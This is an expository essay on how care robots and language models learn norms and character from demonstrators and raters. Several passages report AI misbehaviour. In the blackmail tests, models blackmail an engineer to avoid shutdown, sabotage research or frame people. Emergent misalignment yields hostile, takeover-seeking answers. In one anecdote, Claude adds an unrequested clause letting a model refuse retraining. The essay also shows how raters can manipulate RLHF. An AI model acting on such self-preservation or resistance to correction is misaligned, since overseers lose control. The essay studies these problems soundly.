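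GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty is finding the rule rather than following it. What models learned carried over to layouts they had never seen, such as a library or a bank, where Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time. Four smaller models hardly ever succeeded in any layout.

The human figure is less comparable than it looks because Li and colleagues counted only the best result for each rule. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so about four people attempted each one. The aim was to check that people could solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do.

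The models' guesses improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must stay a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model dropped it only when it was penalized itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others or on both observation and their own experience.

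Part of this gap may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. They told the model in words when it had received a penalty, but it had to spot the red X on other agents in a picture. Its memory covered only the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps when it was penalized. The model could therefore see its own mistakes together, but not the 173 compliant moves. The test would be fairer if the memory also counted what others did without penalty, and such a memory would be easy to add to a care robot.

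The models also inferred too many rules, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did. Opus 5 often ended with four or more. Of all the rules it stated, 43% had nothing to do with the real one, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, so these percentages depend on another model's judgement. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a bent queue, then added an exit route and several no-go areas that didn't exist. Such additions did little to lower Opus 5's score, because the test penalises only violations of the real rule. But in a care home, a robot that avoided imaginary no-go areas might fail to reach someone who needed help.

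Extra training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. The best version learned both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. It raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%, doing better than versions that learned only one of these skills. Even after training, the model hardly revised its guesses when it watched other agents.

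### Quirks copied along with the norm

*Reading the Room*, which Wynn and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether models can separate a norm from the quirks of those who follow it. A newcomer discusses hard exam questions with two other agents, which share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden rule. The 48 possible rules include adding a lightning-bolt emoji to an answer and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the other agents answer "No response."

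The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, did poorly when it could learn only from a record of past discussions, and so did Claude Sonnet. The researchers therefore added the component that edits the newcomer's messages to match the group's transcripts. They too call this a normative module, though theirs looks for rules instead of authorities. They tried four designs, each with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B doing the editing.

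These modules worked unevenly even without quirks. Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 69% of the time on average, and the other two models about 35%. All of them were much better at inserting a symbol than at using a word an exact number of times. With one design, Qwen3 8B began its answers with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time. Such a large gap between two nonsense words suggests that the module hadn't learned the rule itself.

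Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that had no effect on who could take part. The modules copied these as well. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one community, the only rule was to include a lightning bolt. The module's description of the rule correctly included the lightning bolt, but also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The module had therefore mistaken the quirks for rules, rather than just adding them by accident when it rewrote the message.

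This result means less for the simplest module, whose prompt asks it to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts. The quirks are among those patterns, so copying them was a reasonable way to follow the instructions. The evidence is stronger for the contrastive module, which compares accepted messages with rejected ones. Its prompt defines a norm as something that gets people excluded if they don't do it, and asks for the simplest rule that explains the difference. The module copied fewer quirks, but still copied some.

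A newcomer that copies everything may also never discover its mistake. If every message contains the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", the other agents always reply, and their replies seem to confirm all four. The newcomer has to leave something out to learn which one matters. Since the agents enforced the rule every time, four messages would have been enough to test each feature separately. The newcomer had up to 150 rounds of discussion, though in some it could only watch. But none of the modules could plan such a test.

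The researchers also gave imitation a drawback, as Keupp and colleagues had done with children. They limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Most of the modules did much worse at both following the norm and answering the questions, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half.

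Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models went on copying even when it lowered their performance. This is plausible, because performance fell most in the modules that had copied most. But the evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred the copying from the fall in performance. Long transcripts full of sonnets might also have made the norm harder to find. The comparison with children is loose too, because the children had to destroy something valuable, while the models had to stay within a word limit. Zhao's experiment suggests that children will also give something up to perform an action if they think it is the point of the exercise.

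### Why the two tests seem to disagree

NormGym's test of quirks had a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the scripted agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight rules, and it never named the habit as the community's rule.

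The NormGym result is impressive in one respect, because everyone shared the habit and only the absence of penalties distinguished it from the norm. In *Reading the Room*, the quirks belonged to individuals, so a learner could have ruled them out by checking whether both agents had them.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance fell on the other two rules, both of which forbade using a door. In one case, the model wrongly inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the agents' pauses, though it didn't call pausing itself a rule, and it missed the rule about the door. The test also used only rules that the model had already mastered, so it shows little about how habits affect learning when the rule is hard to find.

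The two studies also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often a model copied a quirk, while Li and colleagues checked whether a habit stopped the model from following the norm. A newcomer to the café could follow the rule, pause after every step and still score 100%, and a message with both a lightning bolt and a star would satisfy the other community. So the published scores can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol copied the habit as well.

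The difference in models must explain some of the rest, since GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the small models used for most of *Reading the Room*. But the model in that paper that was best at following norms also copied many quirks, so a more capable model may not be more selective. Running GPT-5.6 Sol as the contrastive module would help settle the question.

The feedback also differed in how narrowly it identified the problem. In NormGym, the red X marks one move by one agent as soon as it happens, so there are few possible reasons for it. "No response" is a reply to an answer of up to 200 words, and any feature of that answer could have caused it. Most human disapproval is more like "No response". For example, a resident who turns away from a care worker rarely says which of the last ten things the worker did was the problem.

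A care robot will therefore need to do more than watch. If it suspects that a behaviour is only a habit, it can ask, or leave out only that behaviour and see how people react. Wynn and colleagues likewise say that future systems should be able to answer whether the community would still have objected without this particular behaviour. The robot should run such experiments only where a mistake would be harmless. It can leave an empty cup on the table instead of the windowsill and see whether anyone minds, but it should ask whether it needs to knock before opening a bedroom door.

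## Choosing role models for a language model's training

A care robot built on a language model will have been trained on text about thousands of care workers before it meets one. This text includes nursing memoirs, inspection reports, novels and relatives' complaints. The training text will also include many stories about robots, some of which turn on the people they serve. The authors and characters in this text are the model's first demonstrators. Developers can't vet them all, but they can leave some out, add others and repeat the ones they want the model to resemble.

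### Goofus and Gallant

An early attempt to teach norms through characters used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip that dates from 1940. The strip shows two characters in the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name labels each action as proper or improper. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the names with pronouns so that a program couldn't classify the actions by name alone.

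The researchers trained several programs on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best one, built on the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% correctly, compared with 61.4% for BERT without this training. Twenty people who tried the task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. The program probably did better than these people because it was trained on hundreds of the comic's verdicts.

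The program did much worse on other stories. Its accuracy was 74.1% on 555 plot ideas from a 1928 handbook for writers, but the paper's other scores imply that about 74% of these ideas had the same label, so always giving that label would have done as well. The result on science fiction plots was similar, with 65% accuracy when about 63% of the plots had the more common label. The program had learned something, since it correctly identified about half of the handbook ideas with the less common label, but it needed further training on each new kind of story to become accurate.

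Frazier and colleagues wanted bad examples as well as good ones because it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A child who leaves the last biscuit for someone else looks just like a child who hasn't noticed it. Seeing Goofus, the bad example, grab the biscuit makes the rule much clearer.

Recognising good behaviour is easier than producing it, however. A chatbot that can tell Goofus from Gallant may still answer like Goofus.

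### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of how a language model comes to behave like one character instead of another. During pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. It therefore learns to portray a huge range of characters, or personas. Later training, including RLHF, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users.

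The three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022. If the idea is right, each training example teaches a model how to answer one question and also gives it evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. The model would then become more like that character in other situations.

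Some odd behaviour fits this account. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a common example in writing about AI takeovers. A description of a character can apparently also work as a demonstration. Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German.

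On a rival view, the language model is like a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. In that case the model would have goals of its own and could stop playing the Assistant, so better role models would improve only the character it plays. Marks and colleagues also describe a milder possibility, in which a model trained to keep users engaged learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters has that aim.

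One of their experiments shows how hard it is to decide between these views. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a *user* flips a coin to decide whether the model will solve a dice problem (heads) or plan the poisoning of a city's water supply (tails). The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the version before post-training showed no such bias. The Assistant's preferences may have affected what the model wrote for the user, or something other than the Assistant may have been shaping the text.

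The persona view is also hard to refute, because one could explain away almost any failed prediction as a poor portrayal of a human-like character. Marks and colleagues may be right to explain some very unhuman behaviour this way, such as a model insisting that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then retracting the claim.

The view could also become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, with no human examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues saw no sign during 2025 that the view was becoming less accurate at predicting what assistants do, but they think it plausible that it will.

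### How a bad example spreads

The best-known evidence for the persona view comes from training models on bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

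Bayes' rule, used earlier for the television rules, shows why this might happen. Suppose a model starts out 90% sure that the Assistant is a careful programmer, with a 9% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that a careful programmer would write a given piece of flawed code 1% of the time, a careless one 20% of the time, and a malicious one 80% of the time.

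| Flawed examples seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| One | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| Three | less than 1% | 12% | 88% |

Real training doesn't work this neatly, since most of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless after training on 6,000 examples. Marks and colleagues also think treating training purely as this kind of updating is too strong.

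The calculation does explain why the user's request matters. If the user asks for insecure code, a careful programmer would write it too, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. Models trained on the same code with such a request did not become broadly misaligned. Developers now use this effect deliberately and call it inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

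Traits other than malice can also spread beyond the behavior a model is trained on. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds and found that it also gave the number of American states as 38, as if the Assistant were living in the nineteenth century.

Later studies looked inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in misaligned versions of GPT-4o that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern increased the misbehaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Anthropic's work on "persona vectors" traced other character traits to similar patterns. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons before and after narrow training, including in misaligned models, and concluded that such training reuses functions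 the neurons acquired in pre-training.

These findings suggest that bad training often brings out a character the model had already learned. But Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may detect reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Stories about bad AIs could have a similar effect without any training on bad conduct. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who varied how often pre-training text described AIs behaving badly or well. More descriptions of bad behaviour produced assistants that behaved worse, and more descriptions of good behaviour produced better ones. (People can also plant such text on purpose, which a later section discusses.)

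### Stories, principles and advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of good example for correcting a fault that Anthropic had found in 2025, when models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

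The researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted the temptation. They then generated new responses in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values. In a third set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
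|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in cases like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the AI's reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In one advice example, a power company's security expert wanted to let automated defences cut off more of the grid without human approval. The AI suggested ways to respond faster, but said the company's engineers and leaders, and perhaps its regulators, should decide how much the defences could cut off without approval.

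Training on the advice worked with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like cases. It also produced the best overall behaviour on a broader automated assessment, where training on test-like cases helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on test-like cases can therefore improve the score more than the behaviour, which can hide a problem.

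Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right as well as seeing it done. The difference between 15% and 3% supports this, because the AI resisted temptation in both sets of examples. But the instruction that produced the best reasons also told the AI to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so some of the improvement may have come from those attitudes rather than from the explanations.

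The method used to write the advice raises the same difficulty. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) in view. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no advice at all, so a mediocre role model helped very little. The rewriting could have improved the answers' reasons, conclusions or tone.

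In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some of the documents were imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. A large mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This drop isn't directly comparable with the fall from 22% to 1%, because the models and tests were different.

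Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. None of the stories targeted the situations in the tests. Many showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a reasonable boundary, and described what it was thinking. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on healthy psychology mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

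The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning designed to make a small Claude model less harmful. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that good role models would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

### How narrowly character can generalise

A model's good conduct can also depend on which character it is playing. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed. A robot with this weakness might behave well as "Claude" and worse after the care home renamed it.

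Lindsey (2026), who also co-wrote the persona paper, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* than Kutasov and colleagues were seven months earlier. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two assessments are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and highlighted the ones that worked unusually well, while Lindsey describes what such training often does. A developer should expect a new set of examples to produce Lindsey's result until tests in very different situations show otherwise.

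Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for training on examples that give reasons. The reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' data were explanations meant for the user, so a model could learn to give admirable explanations for decisions it reached in some other way. Misbehaviour fell, so the training changed more than the explanations, but this does not show that the explanations guided the decisions.

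### Which examples to choose

The best-supported option for a developer is to train on examples that include reasons. These did far better than similar examples with little discussion of values, and the advice set worked even though it did not resemble the tests. Variety seems to help too. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training reduced misbehaviour slightly faster, although the model never needed the tools.

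Idealised characters also work as role models, at least when the text shows what they are thinking, and they are probably necessary for some traits. As Marks and colleagues point out, few people in books are comfortable with being switched off or know how to cooperate with many copies of themselves. But a character who never does anything wrong can't show how to respond to a mistake. A robot that has given a resident the wrong tea needs an example of someone admitting an error.

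Real people with faults could supply that example, but none of these experiments tested them. The work on emergent misalignment suggests caution, because a fault the text treats as normal may spread to the model's other behaviour. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that context can limit the damage. A memoir in which a nurse snaps at a patient and later apologises might therefore be safer than a transcript that records only the snapping. This is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test.

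The case for putting good and bad examples side by side is weaker than it looks from Goofus and Gallant, because Frazier and colleagues never compared their programs with one that had seen only Gallant, and they tested only whether the programs could label behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues took the opposite approach. They instructed Claude never to show a real AI model misbehaving in their documents, in case the trained model learned that this was how it behaves. If a developer does use contrast, the persona view implies that the bad example should clearly be someone other than the Assistant.

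Whoever writes the training examples is also a demonstrator. Claude wrote most of the material in *Teaching Claude Why*, following principles that Anthropic chose, so the question of whose values count arises here too. A model that writes examples may also add its own views. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help create documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude's instructions for generating them included an exception Lundqvist hadn't requested, allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, no matter how many documents it learned from, though the same technique taught it other beliefs.

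This is one user's anecdote, and the training might have failed without the exception. But Lundqvist could find the added clause by reading a prompt. A developer with 12,000 generated stories would have to look for the same idea in how the characters behave, and it may not be stated outright anywhere.

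## Demonstrators who exaggerate to steer the learner

Once people know that a robot is learning from them, they may change what they show it. Suppose five residents of a care home take turns setting the television volume, and the robot will use the average of their settings afterwards. Four of them set it to 2, but Edith wants 4. If she sets it to 4, the robot will use 2.4. If she sets it to 12, the robot will use 4, because (4 × 2 + 12) ÷ 5 = 4. Edith is a real resident with a right to be heard, so the robot can't ignore her as it would an impostor.

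It could use the median instead, which is the middle value when all five are in order. The volume then stays at 2 whatever Edith does. (This works only if each person counts once. The next section discusses people who pose as several.)

The other four can exaggerate too. If the dial runs from 0 to 20, they will turn it down to 0, Edith will turn it up to 20, and the average will be 4. If the dial stops at 12, the average will be 2.4. So the result depends on how the manufacturer numbered the dial, and nobody has shown the robot a volume they like.

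People behave much like this in the laboratory. In Puppe and Rollmann's (2021) *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, participants voted on how to divide a budget between projects. When the outcome was the mean of the votes, which is the robot's rule, participants voted for extremes if the best strategy was easy to see. Results for a version of the median were mixed.

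The median also has a weakness, which Rollmann explains in *Voting over Resource Allocation*. Under the median, a resident never does worse by being honest than by lying, but some dishonest outcomes are also stable. If all five residents set the dial to 12, none of them can lower the median alone, even though they would all prefer a quieter room. Under the mean, only one outcome is stable, and no alternative would suit everyone better.

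### Why no rule removes the temptation

An assistance game models a robot that helps someone without knowing at first what that person wants. When there is only one person, the robot and the person have the same goal, so the person gains by teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The robot tries to maximise their total reward, but each person cares about their own, so a person may gain by misleading the robot.

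In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem that limits what a cleverer rule can do. He called a rule straightforward if everyone has a strategy that serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever other people do. If people may have any preferences, a straightforward rule must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose the outcome, or pick by lottery between rules of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the theorem covers learning from demonstration, because the robot's method is also a rule that turns people's actions into a shared outcome.

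The theorem does not apply to the median here because preferences about volume are single-peaked, meaning that each resident has a favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it. Many preferences are not single-peaked. For example, a resident may be happy with her door wide open or firmly shut but hate having it ajar.

Some researchers hoped that manipulation would at least be too hard to calculate. Fickinger and colleagues show that it is easy against feature matching, a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. The learner counts features of each demonstration, such as minutes spent in the garden, and averages the counts across people. It then looks for rewards that would lead the robot to produce the same average. A manipulator should therefore give the demonstration whose counts come closest to

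*number of demonstrators × the counts she wants from the robot − the total of everyone else's counts*

For Edith, this is 5 × 4 − 8 = 12. In a larger task, a computer can find the closest possible demonstration in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably as the task gets bigger.

The manipulator has to know what everyone else showed. The closest counts may not give her the highest reward, and an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as only an approximate best response. In that paper's test on a small grid, a simulated person did best by being honest when her partner's tastes overlapped with hers, but did better by misleading the robot when her partner wanted something she didn't care about.

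### What happened to Tay

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations and was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as the BBC reported in *Tay*.

Fickinger and colleagues see three problems in the case of Tay. First, people knew they were talking to a learner they could influence. Second, Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, while many users wanted entertainment. Third, some users wanted offensive entertainment that others did not. These pranksters sent Tay extremely racist messages, much as Edith turned the dial to 12, and they sent a great many. Fickinger and colleagues say this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where senders could face consequences for such messages.

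This claim is too strong. Users could also tell Tay to repeat their words, as Neowin reported, so some of the worst tweets involved no learning. Work accounts would probably have discouraged the pranksters, but people using them also write what their employer will accept, so Tay might have learned the employers' standards instead of the users' own.

### Learning from behaviour that matters anyway

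The general remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to observe behaviour that has real consequences for the demonstrator. If Edith has to sit through an evening at volume 12, she has a reason not to choose it. They describe her incentives as

*payoff = β × reward from her own demonstration + reward from what the robot does later*

Here β is the weight she gives to the direct consequences of her demonstration. Suppose that rewards are whole numbers and that nobody can get more than M from the robot's behaviour. Honesty is then always best if β is greater than M. Any demonstration other than a favourite costs at least one point, which counts β times, and no lie can gain more than M. (The paper defines M as the highest reward for a single step, but in a task with several steps the limit has to apply to the total.)

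If rewards can be fractions, β must be greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between the best reward and any lower one. These conditions are demanding. In the paper's simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above 100. On a dial that turns smoothly, γ can be arbitrarily small, so no value of β guarantees complete honesty.

A smaller β still helps. Suppose Edith's discomfort grows with the square of the difference between the volume and 4, and she has to listen to her own setting for one evening. How much she exaggerates depends on how long the robot will control the volume afterwards.

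| Evenings under the robot's control | Edith's best setting | Volume the robot then uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 365 | 11.5 | 3.9 |

The remedy is therefore weakest for a robot that watches briefly and then acts for years. Watching people for longer makes honesty more attractive.

Fickinger and colleagues also calculated the benefit of lying when three people vote on three options and ties are broken at random. Suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4 to her, so she does better by lying.

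Now suppose that she also receives whatever she votes for, and that β is 1. If she is honest, she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and if she lies, she gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. The share of all possible sets of values for which lying can help falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

Even honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best compromise. Suppose one resident values the garden at 0.6, the lounge at 0.4 and the television room at 0, while another values the television room at 0.6, the lounge at 0.4 and the garden at 0. The lounge has the highest total value, but neither resident will lead the robot there. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people take turns choosing what the robot does, and rewarding each person only for options they haven't chosen before. People then choose options in order of preference, which reveals their second choices.

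### What people do when they know an AI is learning

People will give up small amounts of money to teach an AI. In the experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), a partner proposed how to split $10, and the participant could accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than those who didn't, even when they would never encounter the AI themselves.

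Participants sacrificed very little money. In the first experiment, the bonus was 5% of the participant's earnings from one of 24 rounds, chosen at random, so rejecting $3 cost less than one cent on average. The result shows that people depart from their usual behaviour when doing so costs them almost nothing, but it doesn't test the large consequences that the theory requires. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, also found that participants kept up the changed behaviour after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI.

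These participants were showing the AI how they thought it should behave, not steering it for private gain. Their behaviour may be better evidence of their values than the offers they would normally accept. A value learner shouldn't discard such behaviour, but it should record that people knew they were teaching.

People also adapt their behavior when they are the only person the system serves. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 participants a music player. Those told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked them 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time. Nearly half of participants said they adapted in similar ways on real services, and some ignored content they liked so that the service wouldn't show them too much of it. These participants seem to have been compensating for a crude learner rather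 than competing with other users.

How much people adapt depends on what they know. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) found that most participants agreed to AI training without reading how it would use their data, and behaved like people who didn't know about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, but in the first experiment they had chosen to read it, so they may have differed from the start.

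Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied elections by Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its position. Few voters manipulated the result, even when they knew others' preferences, but many more did once they could see others' votes. A robot can therefore reduce exaggeration by collecting everyone's demonstrations before revealing any of them.

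This evidence is relevant to chatbots because standard RLHF combines raters' comparisons much as a Borda count would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, warns that raters start to answer strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers, and it suggests rules that are harder to manipulate. Keeping the rule secret might also help, but people affected by a system have a good claim to know how it weighs their views.

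### Strategic raters in RLHF

A learning method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods that learn from people with different preferences aren't strategyproof.

Their simplest example has two raters and two answers. Suppose Rosa cares only about brevity and Tom only about warmth. Answer A is fairly brief and fairly warm, while answer B is briefer but cold. The system picks the answer with the higher total rating.

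| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Rosa | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to Tom | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1** | 0.75 |
| Value to Rosa if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Rosa pretends and Tom is honest | 0.5 | **0.75** |

By pretending to dislike warmth, Rosa gets the answer she prefers and leaves Tom with nothing.

Raters can exaggerate even if they only choose between pairs of answers. The usual model of a rater, described earlier, treats inconsistent choices as a sign of a weak preference, so a rater who always picks the briefer answer will seem to care intensely about brevity.

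A single strategic rater can do far more damage than Rosa does. In the paper's worst case, the rater claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values, because the answer that has it also gives her a tiny benefit. Her claim outweighs everyone else's mild preferences combined, so the total reward falls from close to the maximum to almost zero. Scaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength would block this attack, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care.

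Complete protection can also lead to much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's work to prove that, with *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy. Suppose one of ten raters makes every decision. One answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while another is worth 0.99 to everybody. She picks the answer she slightly prefers, so the total is 1 instead of 9.9. Choosing the decision-maker at random doesn't help if each rater has a favorite of this kind.

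Their compromise is the pessimistic median. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error. It takes the median value for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. The method is approximately strategyproof because the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks as the data grow, halving when each rater provides four times as many comparisons.

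This guarantee requires people's rewards to be weighted sums of known features. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the full range of policies that lies could produce, and the system must be able to adjust each feature independently. The last condition fails for Rosa and Tom because no available answer combines B's brevity with A's warmth.

The paper also claims that the method approaches the best policy as raters and comparisons increase. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the group grows, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If four fifths of residents want volume 2 and one fifth want 4, the median is 2 and the average is 2.4, however many residents there are.

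### Counting sides instead of strength

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe methods that are fully strategyproof. One is to hold a separate vote on each question and count only which side each person takes, so exaggerating how strongly they feel has no effect. Another is to pick a person at random for each question and follow that person's choice. Ordinary RLHF has the same effect as this random selection if raters always choose the side they prefer and the training questions are typical of those the system will face.

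This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because each question has only two possible answers and each person's benefits add up across questions, so Rosa can't gain by lying about one question to influence another.

The drawback is that minorities with strong preferences lose. Suppose nine residents slightly prefer the corridor light on, a gain of 1 point each, and a tenth can't sleep with it on, a loss of 30 points. Turning it off is better by 21 points in total, but a vote leaves it on every night and a random draw leaves it on nine nights in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly random draws can do in such cases.

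They examined four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, and found only limited losses because this pattern rarely arose. That is encouraging, but their method estimates how strongly people feel partly from how consistently they choose, so it can overestimate how strongly careful people feel.

A designer can also limit how much anyone may lose, then maximise the total benefit within that limit. In the chatbot data from 2,387 people, this protected those whom the other methods harmed, but lowered the average benefit. It also brings back the problem of exaggeration, because the method depends on how badly an outcome would hurt each person, which people can overstate.

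When someone can check answers later, weighting people by accuracy works better than the median. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who report things like traffic jams and want more influence over the system. It proves that giving more weight to workers whose reports turn out to be accurate makes honesty their best strategy. The median also keeps these workers honest, but it never gives full credit to the most accurate one. A care robot could use such weights for reports about who needs help at night, but not for disagreements about how much quiet matters.

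### Who can afford to be heard

Edith may want the television at 4 because she is hard of hearing. At the median volume of 2, she might hear nothing, and an honest demonstration raises the average only to 2.4. Exaggerating may be her only way to get a volume she can use. A method that prevents exaggeration will make demonstrations more honest but may treat her less fairly.

Learning from behaviour that takes effort or sacrifice has a different bias. A nurse can cross the room to change the volume in a few seconds, while a resident with a walking frame may not bother, even if she cares more. Fickinger and colleagues note the same problem with letting people pay to express stronger preferences, since willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much people care when wealth is unequal. Real consequences will keep people honest only if lying would be hard for them to bear.

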